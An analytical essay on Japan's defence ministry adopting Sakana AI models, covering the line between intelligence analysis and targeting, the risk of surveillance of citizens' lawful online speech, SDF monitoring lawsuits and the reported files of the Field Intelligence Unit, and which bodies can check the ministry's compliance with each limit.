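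Sakana AI would have difficulty enforcing its own policy. If a model runs on the ministry's computers with no outside connection, the company can't see what people ask it. It could stop supplying updates if it learned of misuse, but secrecy makes it unlikely to find out. The ministry depends on companies to disclose how their AI works and can't easily check what they tell it.

### When analysis becomes targeting

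One objection to Sakana AI's work is that little separates analysis from weapons. In its 2024 basic policy, the ministry listed detecting targets and analysing intelligence as separate uses of AI. The Defense AI Vision also has seven areas, but the ministry now wants to connect them in one continuous process that starts with gathering information, moves to human judgement and ends with action by units.

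The defence ministry budgeted ¥100.1 billion for unmanned vehicles in fiscal 2026, and its slides from March 2026 list information gathering, targeting and attack together as uses for them. The ministry aims to build a coastal defence system from such vehicles, called SHIELD, during fiscal 2027, when both Sakana AI contracts end. The slides don't mention Sakana AI, but a small model that reports what a drone sees would be useful in such a system.

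A paper from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes a process in which drones and satellites provide precise information about targets, AI helps commanders decide quickly, and guided weapons destroy the targets. Suppose one program identifies a missile launcher in a picture, a second matches it with data from other sensors, and a third ranks it as the most urgent target. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 86% of the time, so about one recommendation in seven contains a mistake. An officer still approves the attack, so none of these programs is a fully autonomous weapon.

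Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the Diet, argues that Japan's exclusively defence-oriented policy wouldn't bind a military AI system itself, which creates a danger of pre-emptive attacks. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported his criticism in *“温水煮青蛙”* (2026). The report also says that the American system Japan plans to introduce was involved in the mistaken bombing of a school in Iran, but it gives no evidence that the software caused the error.

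Daimon is right that software has no legal duties, but the people who use it do, and a program's recommendation wouldn't make it lawful for a Japanese government to strike first. A program designed to minimise losses might still often recommend striking first, since doing so can bring a military advantage. Officers would then have to keep rejecting advice that made tactical sense, possibly with very little time to think.

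International law provides another answer to the objection. Japan joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 2004. The treaty requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whoever or whatever suggested it. Better analysis can help with this. For example, a second picture might show that the supposed launcher is a crane.

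How much checking is "feasible" depends on the time available, so faster systems could weaken this protection in practice. The ministry could reduce the risk by reclassifying an analysis tool whenever someone connects it to a new system. The research guideline already requires checks at important stages, but these end with the research, and someone may connect the tool to a weapon years later.

### When analysis includes lawful speech

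The system that Sakana AI used to study the row with China processed posts in Japanese, which almost certainly included citizens' lawful opinions. Analysts can count the posts that support a narrative without knowing anyone's name. But to distinguish a foreign campaign from genuine anger, they often have to look at when accounts were created, what else they post and which other accounts repeat them. Better detection therefore tends to require more information about individuals, many of whom will turn out to be ordinary citizens.

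Japanese courts have already considered what information the SDF may collect about citizens. A GSDF security unit had recorded protests against the deployment of Japanese troops to Iraq, and citizens sued after the Communist Party published internal documents in 2007. In February 2016 the Sendai High Court awarded ¥100,000 to one man who performed music under a stage name. The unit had found out and kept his real name and workplace, which he hadn't made public.

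The High Court rejected the claims of four of the five people to whom a lower court had awarded damages in 2012, and it didn't order the monitoring to stop. The SDF doesn't necessarily break the law by recording what people do in public, but it can break the law by uncovering the private identity behind a public activity. Yoshinori Onodera, a lawyer who worked on litigation over the SDF's monitoring, told reporters in July 2026 that the government should quickly establish whether the SDF was still systematically collecting personal information without consent, according to Xinhua.

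Like the musician, many social media users post openly under an invented name. Software can compare their writing, photographs and posting times with accounts on other sites and suggest who they are. A person might need days to do this for one account, which used to limit how many people a small unit could investigate, but AI could remove that limit.

The GSDF's Field Intelligence Unit, which reportedly kept files on thousands of civilians, shows why critics doubt that the ministry would restrain itself. Li (2026) writes in *「那究竟算什麼？」*, a summary of Japanese and foreign reports, that the unit's form had 41 items and that one file recorded which whisky a person drank. Members reportedly called their approaches to people "sales" and had a quota of two a month. One university teacher met a member at an academic conference, sent him a research paper and received a thank-you note. The teacher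 later saw the resulting report and found it disgusting.

On 23 October a senior official of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the government's privacy regulator, told a Diet committee that the law clearly prohibits an agency from holding personal information beyond its stated purpose. The official was explaining the law and did not rule on the unit. Sota Kimura, a professor of constitutional law, called for early limits on such activities because the purpose was unclear and he doubted the SDF could manage sensitive information properly.

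At his press conference on 28 July, Koizumi said the ministry hadn't confirmed that members lied about who they were. He declined to discuss the reported documents because the ministry hadn't verified where they came from or whether they were genuine. By November he was refusing to confirm or deny that the documents existed, saying an answer might reveal the SDF's ability to gather intelligence.

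The Chunichi Shimbun, a regional newspaper, accused him of avoiding his duty to explain. On 19 November, the opposition member Kiyomi Tsujimoto called in the Diet for the ministry's inspectors to investigate. She said she had given the government information about conditions abroad when she worked for a non-governmental organisation, and that the unit's work was too important to leave any doubts about it. In September, the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, had called the collection unconstitutional and illegal. In an editorial on 5 December, it still demanded that Koizumi publish the facts.

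Koizumi has a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since people abroad may stop talking to the SDF if their names could leak. But by refusing to say whether files exist, he also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are legal. If the ministry ever used AI to profile citizens, he or a successor could give the same answer.

The ministry could build some privacy protection into the software. The software could replace account names with random codes before analysis and still detect fifty accounts repeating the same message. Staff would need a written reason and a colleague's approval to see the account name behind a code, and the system would delete the data after a fixed period. The Headquarters contract already requires Sakana AI to study legal problems and suggest remedies, so the company could recommend these measures as part of that work.

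### What restraint costs

Supporters of military AI worry more that Japan will move too slowly. At a conference in Tokyo on 23 October, Koizumi said Japan had to detect threats, decide and respond faster than its opponents, according to Guancha's *日本防卫大臣：不能让任何人低估日本* (2026). He expected population decline to shrink the SDF by about 40,000 people by 2035 and 90,000 by 2045. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the same conference that AI would help Japan and the United States decide faster and deter attacks.

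The Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry, wrote in its April report that quick decisions based on combined information now determine whether operations succeed. The ministry also wants the rules to be clear enough that staff don't avoid AI because they are unsure whether they may use it.

These arguments are strongest for missile defence, where waiting a minute for approval could lead to deaths. They are much weaker for an analyst who has a day to write a report. They hardly apply to privacy rules, because a computer can replace names with codes in far less time than the analysis takes. Japan could therefore loosen some limits on command software without loosening those on the collection of personal information.

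### Who can check

The limits differ in legal force and in who can examine whether people obey them:

| Limit | Kind of rule | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 and the laws on the SDF | Binding law | The Diet and the courts |
| The Geneva Conventions and their protocols | Binding treaties | Mainly the government itself |
| The personal information law | Binding law | The privacy commission and the courts |
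| Export principles | Government policy | The officials who approve exports |
| Defense AI Vision | Ministry policy | The ministry |
| AI research guideline | Ministry policy | Ministry panels, with outside advice |
| Sakana AI's defence policy | Company promise | Sakana AI, if it can see how customers use its products |

Bodies outside the ministry can check whether it follows the binding laws, but they need information that the ministry controls. The privacy commission can demand documents and visit offices, but it can only recommend changes to a ministry's practice. Agencies don't have to notify it of files that concern national security. Citizens can go to court, but only if they find out that someone has collected information about them. The Sendai plaintiffs found out through a leak.

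The Diet must approve major defence operations, normally in advance, but it doesn't vote on which online posts an analyst's software reads. The inspectors Tsujimoto wanted to send in can examine internal records, but they report to the defence minister.

Under the Defense AI Vision, one official will be responsible for AI, data and digital technology across the ministry. This should make it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but the same person will both promote the use of AI and control it. The ministry also plans to keep records of how AI influenced decisions. These would be more useful if someone outside that chain of command, such as a Diet committee meeting in secret, could read them.
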